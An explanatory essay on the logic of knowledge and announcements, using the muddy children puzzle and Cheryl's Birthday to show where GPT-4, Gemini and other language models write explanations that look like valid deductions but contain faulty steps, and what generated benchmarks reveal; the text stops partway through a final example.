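# Language model explanations about knowledge that sound valid but contain logical errors

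## Knowledge, announcements and valid deduction

Sileo and Lernould (2023), in *MindGames*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 twenty puzzles about who knows what. They wrote that its reasoning had "the surface form of epistemic reasoning" (reasoning about knowledge) with occasional "glaring mistakes". Their claim is that the text is laid out like a deduction, with premises, intermediate conclusions and a "therefore", but sometimes contains a step that does not follow.

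A step is valid if its conclusion holds in every situation where its premises hold. Most readers can check this unaided for ordinary facts. Steps about knowledge are harder to check because the premises include what other people know, what they know about one another, and what they have not said. Logicians have an exact test for such steps. The logic of knowledge dates from the 1960s, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, and Jan Plaza extended it to announcements in 1989. Researchers have since based many tests of language models on the logic's standard exercise, the muddy children puzzle.

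### Worlds and what an agent knows

A world is one complete way the facts could be. If three children, Alice, Bob and Carol, each have either a muddy or a clean forehead, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds. Three digits identify each world. They stand for Alice, Bob and Carol in that order, with 1 for muddy and 0 for clean, so 110 is the world in which Alice and Bob are muddy and Carol is clean.

An agent (here, a child) knows that a statement is true if it holds in every world the agent cannot rule out. Suppose the real world is 110. Alice sees a muddy Bob and a clean Carol but cannot see her own forehead, so she cannot rule out either 110 or 010. Bob is muddy in both, so Alice knows that he is muddy. She is muddy in 110 but clean in 010, so she does not know whether she is muddy.

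Saying that someone "knows whether" something is true is a weaker claim than saying that they "know that" it is true. Alice knows whether she is muddy if she knows that she is muddy or knows that she is clean, and the phrase doesn't specify which. Sileo and Lernould had two language processing researchers label samples of their puzzles by hand. The researchers averaged 94% correct, and most of their errors came from confusing these two expressions.

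In the usual notation a model M consists of a set of worlds W, a relation ~_a for each agent a that links the worlds a cannot tell apart, and a record of which basic facts hold in which world. "M, w ⊨ p" reads "p is true at world w of model M". The definition of knowledge, as Eckhardt and Pym (2024), in *Inferentialist Public Announcement Logic*, and most other logicians give it, is then:

M, w ⊨ K_a p if and only if M, v ⊨ p for every world v with w ~_a v.

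K_a p means "a knows that p". Agent a knows whether p if K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p holds, where ∨ is "or" and ¬ is "not". Each agent's links form an equivalence relation, which means that every world has a link to itself, links run both ways, and any world reachable by two links is also reachable by one. This guarantees that whatever an agent knows is true, and that agents know when they know something and when they do not. The operators can be nested, so K_a K_b p means "Alice knows that Bob knows that p". It is true at a world if p holds at every world reached from there by following one of Alice's links and then one of Bob's.

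These agents are ideal reasoners. If Alice knows p and knows that p implies q, then by definition she also knows q, regardless of the effort required or the chance of oversight. Sileo and Lernould wrote "can know" in their puzzles because a real person might miss an available inference.

### What an announcement does

A public announcement is a true statement that everyone hears, and that everyone knows everyone hears. It removes the worlds in which it is false. In *To Be Announced*, van Ditmarsch (2020) points out that the words "truthful" and "announcement" in the usual name, "truthful public announcement", are misleading. The statement has to be true, but the speaker doesn't have to be sincere. There doesn't even have to be a speaker, because people can see the new information as well as hear it. He keeps the word "public" because everyone has to take the information in at the same moment.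 Three children visibly standing still can therefore count as an announcement, and the whole puzzle depends on that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) adds the assumption that everyone accepts the statement without question, but notes that this is unrealistic in much of everyday life.

In notation, M|ψ is the model that keeps only the worlds of M where ψ is true. The links among the surviving worlds stay as they were, and so do the basic facts. The formula [ψ]φ reads "after the announcement of ψ, φ holds", and its truth condition is:

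M, w ⊨ [ψ]φ if and only if M, w ⊨ ψ implies M|ψ, w ⊨ φ.

A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If E p means "everyone in the group knows that p", then common knowledge, C p, is the infinite conjunction of E p, E E p, E E E p, .... On the diagram of worlds, this reduces to a finite check of whether p holds in every world reachable from the real one by following any number of links, whichever child each link belongs to. Announcing a plain fact about the world, such as who has mud on their forehead, makes it common knowledge.

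Announcing a true statement about knowledge can make it false. If Alice is muddy but doesn't know it, telling her "you are muddy and you don't know it" makes that sentence false, because she now knows she is muddy. In *Muddy Waters*, van Ditmarsch (2025) calls this the puzzling feature of the logic. It is also why [ψ]φ does not mean the same as "if ψ then φ". For a basic fact p, "after p is announced, Alice knows that p" is a law of logic, but "if p, then Alice knows that p" is not, because p can be true without her knowing it. Anyone writing out a deduction of this kind therefore has to keep track of when each premise about knowledge held, since a premise such as "nobody knows whether they are muddy" can be true at one point and false a moment later.

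### Three children, two of them muddy

The father of the three children says, in front of all of them, "At least one of you is muddy." Then he asks those who know whether they are muddy to step forward, and repeats the request. The children reason perfectly, are honest, and respond simultaneously, and all of this is common knowledge among them. Alice and Bob are muddy and Carol is clean, so the real world is 110.

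| What happens | Worlds it removes | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | none | 000, 100, 010, 001, 110, 101, 011, 111 |
| The father says that at least one child is muddy | 000 | 100, 010, 001, 110, 101, 011, 111 |
| First request: nobody steps forward | 100, 010, 001 | 110, 101, 011, 111 |
| Second request: Alice and Bob step forward, Carol does not | 101, 011, 111 | 110 |

The father's sentence is false only in 000, and its removal takes the count from eight to seven.

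The first round of silence amounts to the announcement that no child knows whether he or she is muddy. With m_a for "Alice is muddy", and so on, Eckhardt and Pym write it as ¬(K_a m_a ∨ K_a ¬m_a) ∧ ¬(K_b m_b ∨ K_b ¬m_b) ∧ ¬(K_c m_c ∨ K_c ¬m_c), where ∧ is "and". This formula is false in 100, where Alice would see two clean faces. The only other world compatible with what she sees is 000, which has already been ruled out, so she would know that she was muddy and would step forward. The same holds for Bob in 010 and for Carol in 001. In the other four worlds, every child still has two possible worlds to choose between. The silence therefore removes 100, 010 and 001 and leaves the four worlds in which at least two children are muddy.

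At the second request, Alice, who had considered 110 and 010 possible, has only 110 left. Bob had considered 110 and 100 possible, and he too has only 110 left. Carol sees two muddy faces, so she still cannot rule out 110 or 111. Alice and Bob therefore step forward, and Carol does not. Alice and Carol would have stepped forward in 101, Bob and Carol in 011, and nobody in 111, so only 110 fits. Carol can now work out that she is clean, and she steps forward at a third request.

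The deduction depends on exactly what the children see at the second request. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic* treats the puzzle from the position of a reader who learns only that some child has stepped forward. That information removes only 111, leaving three worlds, so the reader can conclude that two children are muddy but not which two. The step from "Some child now knows" to "Alice and Bob are the muddy ones" is therefore invalid, though it would be valid if the premise were "Alice and Bob now know and Carol does not." The less specific information is enough for the children, because each can see the other two faces and so can already tell 110, 101 and 011 apart.

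In other starting positions, the difference also affects what the children learn. Van Ditmarsch's *Muddy Waters* gives an example in which only the worlds 000, 100 and 110 are initially possible. In all three, somebody knows his or her own state, so hearing "somebody knows" rules none of them out. But a different set of children steps forward in each world, so seeing who does shows which world is the actual one. Van Ditmarsch reports that, after years of teaching the puzzle, he was somewhat surprised to find that it has two different formalizations.

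The timing of the answers makes a similar difference. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents the example as a dialogue, with the same children and the same sequence of eight, seven, four and one worlds. Carol announces that she is clean in the second round, after hearing Alice and Bob answer. But if the children speak in turn from the start, Alice's first "I don't know" immediately removes 100. Bob, who was hesitating between 110 and 100, then knows that he is muddy and cannot truthfully say "I don't know" after her. The dialogue works only if the answers are simultaneous in round one and successive in round two. The timing doesn't affect who is muddy, but it does affect which lines of the explanation are valid, so a grader who assumes a different convention could mark a sound line wrong or a faulty one right.

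The result holds for any number of children. If m of them are muddy, the muddy ones step forward at request m and the clean ones at request m + 1. van Ditmarsch (2026), in *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle*, proves this by induction, which means showing that a rule holds for the first case and that if it holds for one case, it holds for the next. A single muddy child sees no mud and steps forward at the first request. Suppose that n muddy children would always step forward at request n, and that n + 1 children are muddy. Each muddy child sees n muddy faces, and so thinks that either n or n + 1 children are muddy. If there were n, they would step forward at request n. When no one does, the muddy children conclude that there are n + 1 of them, and they all step forward at the next request.

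The outcome depends on how the father words his request. If he asks those who know *that* they are muddy to step forward, Alice and Bob behave as before, but Carol never steps forward, even once she knows that she is clean.

### Why the father has to speak

Before the father speaks, Alice sees mud on Bob, Bob sees mud on Alice, and Carol sees mud on both. He therefore tells the children something they all know already, but without his announcement none of them would ever have stepped forward.

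The explanation is that although Alice and Bob both know that someone is muddy, Alice does not know that Bob knows it. She cannot rule out 010, the world in which she is clean. In that world Bob would see two clean faces and could not rule out 000, where nobody is muddy. If s stands for "someone is muddy", K_a s and K_b s are true at 110, but K_a K_b s is false. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, make this argument with the same two children and then extend it to k muddy children. Before the announcement, "everyone knows that everyone knows that … someone is muddy" is true if "everyone knows" occurs k − 1 times and false if it occurs k times. The muddy children need the version with k. The father's announcement makes that version and every longer one true by ruling out the world where nobody is muddy.

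The lists of worlds lead to the same conclusion. Without the announcement, all eight worlds are possible. For each child in each world, another possible world differs only in that child's own forehead, so no child knows his or her own state. Silence after a request rules out only the worlds in which some child would have spoken. There are none here, so the silence after the first request removes no worlds, and the children know no more at the second request than they did at the first.

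Halpern and Moses observe that it would not help for the father to tell each child the same sentence privately, provided the others do not notice. Van Ditmarsch's history of the puzzle has a more elaborate version, adapted from an older story about letters that arrive on unpredictable days. The father promises that at some point he will privately give each child an envelope with factual information about the mud. All the children receive their envelopes before his first request. If only one child is muddy, she steps forward, but if two are muddy, neither ever does. Anne, who is muddy, sees that Bill is muddy and has not moved, but she cannot tell whether this is because he sees mud on her or because he has not yet received his envelope.

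That variant is useful to remember when reading explanations, because the wording of a step may not show whether it is valid. "Bill did not step forward, so he must see mud on someone else" is valid in the ordinary puzzle, given that Anne can see Carol's clean face and everyone heard the father. The same sentence is invalid when envelopes replace the speech.

### Answer, validity and faithfulness

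Judging an explanation of the puzzle means checking separately whether the answer is right, whether the steps are valid, and whether the text reflects what actually produced the answer, because an explanation can fail any one of these checks and still pass the others.

The following invented explanation correctly answers "Who is muddy?" but contains an invalid inference: "Nobody stepped forward at first, so at least two children are muddy. Alice sees only one muddy face, so she knows that she is muddy, and the same goes for Bob. Carol sees two muddy faces, and there are two muddy children, so she knows that she is clean." The vocabulary and the order of the steps are right, and every inference holds except Carol's, which changes "at least two" to "two". At that stage she cannot rule out that all three children are muddy (111). The error is easy to miss because Carol *is* clean, so the explanation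 attributes to her a true belief that she has no grounds for yet.

If the question were "Who steps forward at the second request?", the same slip would produce a wrong answer, with Carol joining the other two. Whether an error lowers final-answer accuracy, the share of problems answered correctly, can therefore depend on what the puzzle asks. Step validity, meaning whether a step follows from the problem and the steps already established, does not depend on the question. Anyone can check it by listing the worlds, and existing software can compute the updates.

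The opposite mismatch, valid steps with a wrong answer, is possible because the answer and the deduction may be separate parts of the output. The GPT-4 reply printed in *MindGames* gives the verdict first and the reasons after it. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) requires this order: the model must write its answer with no additional text, then explain its reasoning on a new line. Because a language model produces text from left to right, the answer is already fixed when the explanation starts. A flawless deduction can therefore follow a wrong answer and contradict it, or follow a right answer that was not derived from it.

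That last relation is called faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. The same question arises for a reasoning trace, the text that newer "reasoning" models write before they answer, although a trace comes early enough to have influenced the answer. When a model gives the right answer and reproduces the eliminations without a mistake, it may have reached the answer through something like those eliminations. It may instead have matched the problem to a famous one and supplied the famous solution, which is called template use. There are many solutions to copy. Van Ditmarsch found the puzzle in a 1942 book of mathematical recreations, where three philosophers have black paint on their faces, and by his account it was established folklore from the 1950s onward. A model could also get the standard answer by counting the muddy children and applying the rule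 that m muddy children step forward at request m, without reasoning about possible worlds. On the ordinary puzzle, elimination and template use could produce identical text.

Listing worlds cannot show whether an explanation is faithful, because it only compares sentences with the problem. Faithfulness is a relation between a sentence and a process inside the model, so evidence about it has to come from elsewhere, such as altering the problem or intervening on the text. Validity and faithfulness can also differ. If a model reached its answer by treating "at least two" as "two", an explanation that includes this error is faithful but invalid, and a corrected version would be valid but unfaithful.

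Sileo and Lernould read GPT-4's answers and found steps that did not follow, so their 2023 remark is about validity. A faulty step is equally compatible with a model that was not reasoning, as the phrase "surface form" may suggest, and with one that was reasoning and made a mistake.

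## Errors found by reading chat transcripts

Sileo and Lernould made their remark about "glaring mistakes" after briefly reading GPT-4's answers in May 2023, and they printed one of them as an example. The problem it tries to solve is easy, so it is possible to say exactly where the answer goes wrong.

### Robert and the mirror

Robert and another person are in a room with a mirror and can see each other. They hear a public announcement that someone's forehead is muddy, and then hear twice that not everyone's forehead is muddy. GPT-4 had to say whether this statement is true or false: "Robert can now know whether or not everyone's forehead is muddy."

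It is true that Robert knows whether everyone is muddy. The possible worlds are 00, 10, 01 and 11, where the first digit is Robert's forehead and 1 means muddy. The first announcement removes 00, the second removes 11, and the repetition removes nothing. Not everyone is muddy in either remaining world, so Robert knows that not everyone is muddy. He has also just been told this directly.

GPT-4 answered "False" and then repeated the verdict in the wording of the question, saying that Robert "cannot know for certain" whether everyone is muddy. It then listed the given statements accurately, except that it harmlessly left out the repeated announcement. After the list, it drew its only inference, that the second announcement lets Robert work out that at least one of the two foreheads is clean. This inference is valid and is enough to reach the right answer, because anyone who knows that at least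 one person is clean knows that not everyone is muddy.

GPT-4's explanation continues with "However" and a final sentence to the effect that "this information alone" does not let Robert determine whether his own forehead is muddy. The statement being tested was about everyone's forehead, but the justification for the verdict is about Robert's. The switch is easy to miss because the muddy children puzzle normally asks about a child's own forehead.

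The last sentence is true or false depending on what "this information alone" covers. If it means only the announcement that not everyone is muddy, the sentence is true but irrelevant. If it means everything in GPT-4's list, the sentence is false, because Robert can look in the mirror. Sileo and Lernould put the mirror in some of their problems so that each person can see every forehead, including their own. GPT-4 repeated the sentence about the mirror but didn't use it. Robert could also work out whether he is muddy without the mirror. Only the possibilities 10 and 01 are left, so he is clean if he sees mud on the other person and muddy if he doesn't. "False" is therefore the wrong answer to both the substituted question and the original one.

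Another slip would also explain the verdict. "Robert knows *that* everyone is muddy" is false because nobody can know something untrue, so a model that confused "whether" with "that", as the human labellers sometimes did, would also answer "False". GPT-4's explanation uses "whether or not" throughout, which points to the switch of foreheads. But GPT-4 wrote the explanation after giving the verdict, so a reader cannot tell from it which slip produced the verdict, or whether either did.

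The remark is based on only 20 randomly chosen problems, of which GPT-3.5 answered 12 correctly (60%) and GPT-4 answered 14 (70%). Someone who tossed a coin for each answer would get at least 12 right about 25% of the time and at least 14 right about 6% of the time, so the scores are weak evidence about either model's ability and even weaker evidence of a difference between them. Sileo and Lernould counted correct answers but did not report how many of the 20 explanations contained a mistake.

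Sileo and Lernould also printed a GPT-3.5 reply to a puzzle about three people who can see one another. The three hear that someone is muddy, and then that one of them, Herbert, knows whether someone is muddy. The second announcement rules out no possibilities, because everyone learned from the first that someone is muddy. GPT-3.5 had to judge the statement that Herbert can now know that he himself is muddy. It replied that the information did not settle the matter, which Sileo and Lernould report as its usual answer. Read literally, this is correct, because the statement is true if only Herbert is muddy and false in the six other possible cases. The test labels the statement false because it counts a statement as true only if it follows from the premises.

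GPT-3.5's reasons were worse than its verdict. The first was that nobody can tell from the premises whether Herbert *is* muddy, but the question was whether Herbert can *know* it. The second was that he might know from additional information "not provided in the premise", but the premise does provide it, since Herbert can see the other two foreheads.

### Cheryl's Birthday

The other well-known set of transcripts concerns a puzzle about a date. Joseph Yeo, a mathematics educator in Singapore, adapted it from an older puzzle for a 2015 school competition. According to Van Ditmarsch, Hartley and colleagues (2017), who include Yeo, the puzzle went viral that April after a television presenter who disagreed with his wife about the answer posted it on Facebook.

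Cheryl gives Albert and Bernard ten possible dates for her birthday:

- 15, 16 or 19 May
- 17 or 18 June
- 14 or 16 July
- 14, 15 or 17 August

Cheryl tells Albert only the month and Bernard only the day, and both know who was told which. Albert says he doesn't know when her birthday is, but he knows Bernard doesn't know either. Bernard says he didn't know at first but now does. Albert says he now knows too.

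Each date is a possible world. Albert cannot tell apart two dates in the same month, and Bernard cannot tell apart two dates with the same number. Albert first says that he doesn't know the birthday, which adds no information because every month on the list has at least two dates. He then says he knows that Bernard doesn't know it either, which rules out all five dates in May and June. The numbers 18 and 19 each occur only once, so Bernard would know the birthday if he had heard either one. If Cheryl had told Albert "May", the birthday could have been the 19th, and if she had told him "June", it could have been the 18th, so in neither case could he be sure that Bernard didn't know.

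Bernard can make the same elimination, and he then says he knows the date. If his number were 14, he could not tell whether the month was July or August, which rules out 14 July and 14 August. That leaves 16 July, 15 August and 17 August. Albert could not know the date if his month were August, so the birthday is 16 July.

The first step matters most, and it depends on an easily missed distinction between Bernard not knowing the birthday and Albert knowing that Bernard doesn't know it. Bernard's not knowing removes only two dates, 19 May and 18 June, while Albert's knowing this removes five. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues write the stronger statement as K_A ¬⋁K_B p_d, where p_d means that the birthday is date d and ⋁ means "for at least one of the dates". Dropping the K_A leaves only the weaker statement that Bernard doesn't know.

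Yeo thinks the puzzle got so much attention because people argued over whether the answer was 16 July or 17 August. The wrong answer, 17 August, would be correct if the conversation were slightly different. Suppose Bernard speaks first and says he doesn't know the date, which removes 19 May and 18 June. Albert then says he doesn't know either, which removes 17 June, the only date left in that month. Among the seven remaining dates, 14, 15 and 16 each occur twice and 17 occurs once, so when Bernard says he now knows, the date must be 17 August. Each elimination is valid, but this reasoning assumes Bernard told Albert he didn't know, when in the actual puzzle Albert worked that out from the month.

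### Six runs at the Bank for International Settlements

In *Testing the cognitive limits of large language models*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, Perez-Cruz and Shin (2024) gave GPT-4 this puzzle six times, each time in a new session. In the first three runs, which used the 2015 wording, GPT-4 always got the date right and explained it faultlessly, in a different style each time. The variety impressed them. They saw "no hint of rote learning" in it and took it as some support for the idea that GPT-4 was reasoning.

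The other three runs used different names and months. Cheryl, Albert and Bernard became Jonnie, John and Jon. May, June, July and August became October, January, April and December, in that order. The day numbers stayed the same, so the correct answer was 16 April. GPT-4's reasoning went wrong in all three runs.

The faulty step in the first of these came when GPT-4 interpreted John's opening statement. It wrote that the birthday "cannot be May or June", because then "there would be a chance that Jon could know the birthday" if his number were 18 or 19. It concluded, "Thus, we can eliminate October 19, January 17, and January 18."

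GPT-4's explanation mentions May and June, which do not occur in the altered puzzle. Perez-Cruz and Shin call this "muscle memory" from the original wording. If October and January are substituted, GPT-4's reason is correct, but it is a reason for removing whole months. GPT-4 removed all of January but only one date in October, when it should have eliminated 15 and 16 October as well. No single principle gives that result. Removing only the dates on which Jon would know the answer eliminates 19 October and 18 January, while removing the months in which he might know it eliminates all five dates.

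Perez-Cruz and Shin diagnose a failure of counterfactual reasoning, meaning reasoning about what would be true if something false were true. That diagnosis seems slightly off for this step. GPT-4 correctly reasoned that if Jon had heard 18 or 19, he would have known. It went wrong when it turned that counterfactual into a list of dates.

They also write that "no further progress is possible" after this misstep, and that GPT-4 did not stop because it was unaware of its own ignorance. It went on to give 17 December as the answer. But further progress is possible, as the following calculation shows. The calculation, which is not in the bulletin, correctly applies the rest of the conversation to the seven dates that GPT-4 had not ruled out.

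| Statement | Dates left by valid deduction | Dates left if GPT-4's first step stands |
|---|---|---|
| John doesn't know, and knows that Jon doesn't | 14, 16 April; 14, 15, 17 December | 15, 16 October; 14, 16 April; 14, 15, 17 December |
| Jon now knows | 16 April; 15, 17 December | 17 December |
| John now knows too | 16 April | 17 December |

In the right-hand column, 14, 15 and 16 each occur in two months, so only 17 would let Jon know the date. This gives 17 December, which was GPT-4's answer. A careful reasoner who had made that one mistake would have seen no reason to stop. The quoted step doesn't show whether GPT-4 reasoned this way, but a single incomplete elimination is enough to produce the wrong date, even if every later step is valid.

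The right-hand column also matches the mistaken human solution, with different dates. October stands for May, January for June and December for August, so the three dates GPT-4 removed correspond to 19 May, 17 June and 18 June, and its answer corresponds to 17 August. The step reads as if the reason came from the correct solution and the eliminations from the wrong one. GPT-4's training text probably contained both solutions, since people had argued about the puzzle widely online, but it is a guess that this caused the error.

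A reader who distrusts the explanation can test the answer instead. If the birthday were 17 December, John would know only the month. After Jon's statement he still could not tell whether it was the 15th or the 17th, so he could not truthfully say that he knew. This test works only if the reader redoes the first elimination. If 15 October stays on the list, Jon would not have known the date on hearing "15", and John's last statement would seem consistent with 17 December.

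In the second altered run, GPT-4 again mentioned May and June, made several logical errors and gave a wrong date. In the third, its reasoning also went wrong, but it gave the correct date, 16 April, which Perez-Cruz and Shin say came "with no reasoning offered". A grader who checked only the final answer would have missed the errors in that run.

With only six runs, the contrast between the two wordings is suggestive for the explanations and weak for the final answers. If the wording made no difference, three faultless explanations spread at random over the six runs would all fall on the original wording 1 time in 20. Four correct answers spread the same way would include all three runs with the original wording 1 time in 5. The cause of the contrast is also unclear. The new names and months don't change the logic, but Jonnie, John and Jon are harder to tell apart than Cheryl, Albert and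 Bernard, for people too, and the months are no longer in calendar order. Because all of these changed at once, the drop could be explained equally well by the new wording being unfamiliar or by its being more confusing.

The runs also covered only one model and one form of prompt. Perez-Cruz and Shin say that earlier GPT versions and other models did worse, but don't report those outputs. In their *Online annex for "Testing the cognitive limits of large language models"*, they explain that they did not ask GPT-4 to work step by step or adjust its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. They consider such help irrelevant because it mainly teaches the user how to get the desired answer, and they wanted to know whether the model could produce a reliable argument unaided. That is reasonable to test, but it leaves open whether GPT-4 could have solved the altered puzzle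 under other conditions. They also predicted that the flaw would soon disappear because the bulletin would become training text, so a newer model's success on the puzzle about Jonnie's birthday would prove little.

### Kinds of error

The GPT-4 transcripts contain five recognisable kinds of error, and each calls for a different check.

| Error | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Question replaced | GPT-4 answers about Robert's forehead instead of everyone's | Compare the subject of the last sentence with the subject of the question |
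| Given fact ignored | The mirror appears in the list and nowhere else | Ask what each given fact contributes to the argument |
| Incomplete elimination | 15 and 16 October stay on the list | Write out all the remaining worlds after the step |
| Detail imported from the familiar version | May and June | Look for every name and date in the problem as given |
| Conclusion without support | 16 April in the last run | Find the step that removed each rejected alternative |

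One sentence can contain more than one of these errors, as the step about October and January does. Some errors also matter more than others. Writing "May" for "October" is a minor error if the step still removes the right dates, but leaving two October dates on the list ruins the result. A casual reader will notice the imported month. Noticing the incomplete elimination requires working out the step independently, so the explanation no longer saves the reader any effort.

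Research on other kinds of puzzle uses similar categories. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) has labels for misrepresented evidence, improper elimination of candidates, and "fortuitous correctness", where a flawed premise happens to lead to a correct conclusion.

### Transcripts from newer models

Nobody seems to have published a comparable transcript of a 2025 or 2026 model working through the muddy children puzzle or Cheryl's Birthday. For *Beyond Memorization*, researchers read 300 of the reasoning traces that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote on variants of the muddy children puzzle. They sorted the traces by whether the model was matching the problem to a known puzzle or reasoning about possible worlds. This sorting doesn't show whether the steps were valid, and the paper includes counts and prompts but no traces.

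The closest recent material is in *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which introduces 500 short questions about stories. In each one, the reader learns something that a character does not, and the model has to predict what the character will do next and give its reasoning. The paper includes several of the replies.

In one story, the narrator breaks into an alien control room full of "symbols I can't read". The symbols on a green button mean "Double-press Recall". Officers burst in, and the question is whether the narrator will ask them for an escort or double-press the button to escape. All six models whose replies appear in the paper chose the button, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. After about 2,100 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the narrator "knows from the symbols"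 what the button does, which contradicts the story. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that the narrator follows "the translated instruction", although nobody in the story translates anything.

This is the mirror error again, in which the argument ignores a given fact. It infers "the narrator knows that p" from "p is true". The example is not entirely fair, since the first-person narrator cannot read the symbols but tells the reader what they mean. Some of the same models got other cases right. In a story about a wedding, the bride secretly plans a thank-you dance with an old friend. GPT-5 predicted that he would leave early, and gave as one reason that he "doesn't know" about the dance. DeepSeek-R1 predicted that he would stay for it.

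In another of their tests, models judge whether a story contains a logical error. In one story, a girl privately thinks of her chores as "secret witch training with the mysterious woman", and later her father, who has no way of knowing the phrase, uses it word for word. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all found the story consistent, and none of them examined what the father could have known. Their replies still look thorough. Gemini 3 Pro went through the characters, the timeline and a pair of gloves under four numbered headings. It supported one point by saying that the narration calls a claim "the truth", but that phrase does not appear in the story.

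*AI Confidently Wrong* is a note on a July 2026 transcript of an exchange with a paid version of ChatGPT. The exchange concerns a disjunctive syllogism, the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to "B", and involves no reasoning about knowledge. According to the note, ChatGPT did not treat two statements as contradictory although the user had stipulated that they were, and it confused whether the premises were true with whether anyone had demonstrated them. Asked repeatedly whether the argument was sound, it went from a qualified yes to no and back to yes with no new information. The note also lists as an error that ChatGPT formalised "something exists" as ∃x(x=x) without comment. That is more debatable, because the formula is a common rendering, though it is true by definition in standard logic and so a poor way to express a claim that might have been false. This is one user's account of one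 conversation, which the user chose because it went badly.

The replies printed in Yang and colleagues' paper are also illustrations, but its scores cover all 500 questions. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the character's action correctly 69% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 67% and GPT-5 58%. Guessing would give 50%, and two people who each tried 50 of the questions averaged 92%. When Yang and colleagues told the models to pay attention to what the character knows, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points on average, and the best model reached 85%. Many of the original mistakes therefore came from models that could track a character's knowledge but did not do so unless told to.

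## Tests with generated puzzles about knowledge

A few transcripts can show what kinds of mistake a model makes, but not how often it makes them. To measure that, researchers write programs that generate hundreds of puzzles and compute the correct answer to each. Most of these tests score only the answer, but they still help in judging explanations because they show when a model could have reached the right answer without using the deduction it writes down.

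### MindGames

Sileo and Lernould generated the puzzle about Robert and the mirror, along with thousands of others, for a benchmark called MindGames. The puzzles use four situations, which differ in what each person can observe at the start.

| Situation | Fact about each person | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Forehead | Has a muddy forehead | Everyone else |
| Forehead with mirror | Has a muddy forehead | Everyone |
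| Thirst | Is thirsty | Only that person |
| Cards | Picked a red card | A random selection of people, listed in the puzzle |

Each puzzle begins with an announcement that the fact is true of someone. Any further announcements state either a plain fact or what somebody can or cannot know. The last line is a statement to judge as true or false, and it can be nested one level deeper than the announcements, as in "Alice can know that Bob cannot know whether Carol is thirsty." Sileo and Lernould made 80% of the knowledge claims in the announcements negative, since hearing that somebody doesn't know something is often informative. A logic program labelled each statement, so the labels don't depend on human judgement. The test set has 400 puzzles for each situation, and half of the statements are true.

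In their main experiment, Sileo and Lernould checked only whether a language model gave a higher probability to "True" or to "False" as its continuation, so the models did not explain their answers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models did not clearly improve with size, from about 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to about 174 billion. Models from the open Pythia family improved with size only when the prompt included five solved examples. Newer models have long since replaced both families, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

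A result about a much smaller model remains more relevant. Sileo and Lernould trained a classifier with a core of 44 million parameters on 11,200 labelled puzzles, and it judged 83% of the validation puzzles correctly. The classifier outputs only a label. They assumed that the puzzles it got right with high confidence contained cues that gave the answer away.

One easily found cue of this kind is the combination of "mirror" and "can know whether". In the mirror situation everyone sees every forehead, so any statement that someone "can know whether" a forehead is muddy is true, whatever the announcements were. A person who marked all such statements as true would have judged the one about Robert correctly, whereas GPT-4 gave an orderly list of premises and judged it incorrectly.

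Sileo and Lernould did not report which cues their classifier used, and it may have picked up some of the logic as well. The 83% is also hard to compare with guessing, because they describe balancing true and false statements only for the final test set. Still, the classifier's results show that a run of right answers on such puzzles does not prove that a model went through the deduction in words.

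### Gemini's reasoning traces

Adi Gabay, Gabriel Stanovsky and Liat Peterfreund wrote *Beyond Memorization* in two versions, with different puzzles and different evidence. The first version has three levels of difficulty:

1. The ordinary muddy children puzzle with ten children, in which the father announces that at least some number of them are muddy.
2. The same logic in a story about gymnasts who may have qualified for an Olympic final. The model plays a famous person whose real life may conflict with the story, such as the singer Lizzo.
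3. The gymnasts again, but each now knows the results of only some of the others. A table of ones and zeros shows who knows whose result, and the coach announces an upper limit on the number of finalists.

The 300 Gemini 2.5 Pro traces the researchers read came from this version, 100 from each level. The last column gives the share of these traces in which the model explicitly matched the problem to a known puzzle.

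| Level | Accuracy | Traces with explicit template use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary puzzle | 97.6% | 62% |
| 2. New story | 96.7% | 54% |
| 3. Partial views | 66.8% | 15% |

Gemini did well at the first level with or without an explicit template. Even if all its wrong answers came from the 38% of traces that did not name a known puzzle, about 94% of those traces would still have led to the right answer.

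At the third level, template use nearly disappeared. The traces referred instead to Kripke models, the logicians' name for worlds with links between them, and to the elimination of worlds. Accuracy nevertheless fell by about 30 percentage points. Misapplied templates cannot account for most of the failures, at least not explicit ones. Even if all of the 15% of traces with a template ended in a wrong answer, more than half of the wrong answers would have come from the other traces. (Both calculations assume that the 100 traces are typical of the level.)

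This is the closest result in a newer model to what Sileo and Lernould described in GPT-4. Gemini used the right vocabulary and general method, but about a third of its answers were wrong. The cause is unclear. One misread digit in the table can make a long elimination fail. A trace that never mentions the muddy children puzzle may still rely on that puzzle, and a model can also name the puzzle and then carry out the eliminations properly.

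### A shortcut for the ordinary puzzle

The template works so well on the first two levels because the puzzle reduces to a formula when everyone sees everyone else. The muddy children, the successful gymnasts and their counterparts in other stories are called "marked" here. There are k marked agents, and the announcement is "at least q of you are marked".

If k = q, each marked agent sees only q − 1 marked agents. Since there must be at least q, each marked agent knows in round 1 that it is marked. Each additional marked agent delays this by one round, by the same induction as in the muddy children puzzle, where q = 1. The marked agents therefore know in round k − q + 1. The unmarked agents know in round k − q + 2, because they must first hear the marked agents say that they know. With five marked agents and an announcement of "at least three", the marked agents know in round 3 and the others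 in round 4.

The formula needs only two numbers and no worlds. It is a correct theorem about these puzzles, so using it is not a mistake.

The formula fails when some agents see less than others. For example, three agents, a, b and c, hear the announcement "At least two of you are marked." Agent a sees only b, agent b sees a and c, and agent c sees nobody. Who sees whom is common knowledge among them. Agents a and c are marked, and b is not.

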